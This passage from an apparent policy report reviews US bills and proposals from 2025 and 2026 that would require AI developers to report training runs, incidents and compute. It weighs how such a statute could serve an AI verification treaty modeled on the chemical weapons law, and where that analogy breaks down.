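This process can still fail. If Congress copied the president's power to refuse inspections, the visit might never happen. If it copied the 1998 fines, they would be trivial next to the cost of this run, about $210 million at $2 per chip per hour. Congress and the agencies might also be as slow as they were in the 1990s. But a company could no longer argue that the treaty was an improper reason to ask, because the statute would name the treaty as the reason.

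### Proposals for a new federal duty

Members of Congress and one advocacy group have proposed several new federal duties for AI developers. All were written for domestic purposes, and none is known to provide for a foreign inspector or a joint commission.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What companies would provide | To whom | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Incident reports, risk reports and outside audits | Commerce's AI testing centre | Testing methods and standards, with allies |
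| FRONTIER Act, drawn from that draft | Introduced July 2026, not passed | Incident reports, risk reports, outside assessments and ownership details | A new Commerce under secretary | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unveiled July 2026, not passed | Incident reports | Federal government; Homeland Security could order shutdowns | None known |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025, not passed | Models for testing before release | Energy Department | None known |
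| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026, not passed | Unclear, since it is mainly a ban | It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | None known |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal | Published October 2026, not a bill | How they use AI to develop new models | Federal government | None known |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page draft to gather comments before formally introducing it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The draft would preempt state AI laws for three years.

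The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company using information it gave the testing centre. Sending the information privately to a commission might not break this rule, but if the commission found a discrepancy, the Commerce Department could have trouble acting on it. The section that establishes the centre would also expire after three years, enough time for six declarations.

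Six House members introduced the draft's main provisions as a separate bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In June, the House science committee advanced a related Obernolte bill that would write the testing centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

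The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the July attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell outside SB 53, would probably have qualified. A developer that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A large developer could not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement would list only its owners, offices and contacts, with nothing about its chips.

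The bill's most useful part for a treaty covers very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, give it access to records, staff and systems, and accept an assessment at least every six months. After each assessment, the developer would send Commerce a report with any "additional information" that the under secretary required by regulation. Commerce might use that clause to ask for the number of operations behind each model, on the same cycle as the sample agreement. A court might find that counting operations for a treaty partner has little to do with catastrophic risk, the bill's subject.

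The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) goes through all nine sections of the bill and mentions no transfer to a foreign government. It does describe a preemption clause aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, so the federal reports would replace the state ones. To serve the sample agreement, the bill would need at least four additions:

- a reporting duty for anyone who owns a cluster above the agreed size, whether or not they train models
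- the operations, dates and location of each training run
- a clause sending the data to the joint commission, much as the bill already lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports
- a warrant procedure for foreign inspectors

Congress would also have to change how the threshold works. The under secretary could raise it above 10^26 but never lower it. If the under secretary raised it, the American declaration would omit runs that the agreement still required the United States to declare.

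Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, generally, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. At $2 per chip per hour and 40% of theoretical speed, 10^26 operations on H100s cost about $140 million, so the bill would cover such a run today. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill, whereas a treaty threshold set in operations would not change with price. Fines could reach $20 million a day, the highest in any of these bills.

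A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make Energy Department testing mandatory before release for models above a set amount of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Hawley welcomed Trump's June order on voluntary cyber testing but wanted "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would suit a treaty that compared test results, but the sample agreement does not compare them, and the bill would not help with the cluster list.

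The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed precursor traits, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Of the bills, only this one comes close to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans large training runs outright. To enforce a ban, the new department would have to find out who was training what, but it is unclear what developers would have to file or whether the department could share it.

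Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The sample agreement does not require this disclosure. A treaty meant to slow AI systems that improve themselves would need to require it, because the number of computing operations does not show how much of the research the AI did.

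A narrower Senate bill from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would work through contracts. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their model weights and training, and certify their answers every 90 days. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) also lists the companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May. They include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, so the bill might reach some of the cloud companies that the other proposals leave out. It would miss companies whose Pentagon deals fall below the threshold, and Anthropic, which has no part in the May agreements.

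### What happens to the bills in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. The DPA Modernization Act, which would rewrite parts of section 705, lapses too unless Congress enacts it first. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation is not a bill, so the deadline does not affect it.

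A Senate AI bill also expired in the previous U.S. Congress. Its findings cited 2023 testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier AI. In December 2026, Congress is still debating how to fill this gap.

The current bills had little momentum in autumn 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a committee vote that month with new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

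Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January, as Smith notes. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, so it could return quickly. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A statute to implement a treaty he had signed would be easier to pass, since he would presumably want it.

### Where the chemical analogy fails

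The statute in the worked example copies the chemical weapons law almost step by step. AI differs from the chemical industry in ways that would make an exact copy work badly, though the problem each difference causes can be at least partly fixed.

Very few AI companies would have to report. Planners in 1997 expected the chemical treaty to cover thousands of American plants, so a national total revealed little about any one of them. In 2024 Commerce expected at most 15 companies to pass its AI thresholds. If three developers declared runs in the same half-year and the government published the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure for the other two.

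One remedy is to declare ranges, as the chemical treaty does for ordinary organic chemicals, but this weakens the check. If the Texas run appeared only as "between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations", it would account for anywhere from 27% to 80% of what the cluster could have done, and the commission could not tell whether there was room for a second large run. It would be better to send exact figures to a few commission staff, publish no totals, and let the staff tell their governments only about discrepancies, though this relies on staff from a rival state keeping the figures secret. Having so few companies does have one advantage, which is that Commerce could negotiate a facility agreement with each.

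The information has military value. Chemical companies mainly fear that disclosure will help competitors work out their processes, but the address and power supply of the largest American AI cluster could help a foreign air force target it. A president would be tempted to withhold that information on national security grounds. The classified agreement on site coordinates that accompanied the START treaty suggests a way to handle locations.

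Military uses of the chips are harder to disclose. The two states could agree to count every chip but let each side keep the use of a fixed share private. Unlike an open-ended national security exception, this would limit how much either side could hide.

Inspectors could not confirm that a declared model existed only at its declared site, because a model can be copied while the original stays in place. They can account for a chemical such as thiodiglycol by comparing what went into a plant with what came out, because a tonne that leaves is no longer there. A copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

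The sample agreement mostly avoids this problem because it counts training runs and chips, which can't be copied like files. But a developer could train a model in a third country and bring the weights home, and neither state would have to declare the run. The statute could cover all runs on American soil, as the chemical law does for plants, and American companies' runs abroad, as Commerce's 2024 draft would have done by including foreign branches. However, the agreement would have to cover foreign runs before the government could use the statute to report them to the commission.

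A site visit cannot reveal some of the facts that matter. Inspectors can find an undeclared chemical by taking a sample from a plant, but they cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nor can they see what a model can do or how much of the research the developer has handed over to AI. Testing the model does not settle the matter either, because there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

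Compulsory logs, checked by repeating part of the training, would help show what the chips were doing. Inspectors would need documents and interviews to learn how a company does its research. Employees know more about this than any log would show, so the statute should protect those who speak to a treaty inspector.

Capabilities are better left out of a first agreement. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and the institute notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a critical incident that companies must report. A duty to declare "dangerous capabilities" would probably be delayed in the same way. Officials can also disagree about how to count chips and operations, but a number format and a formula in the treaty's annex would settle most of those disputes.
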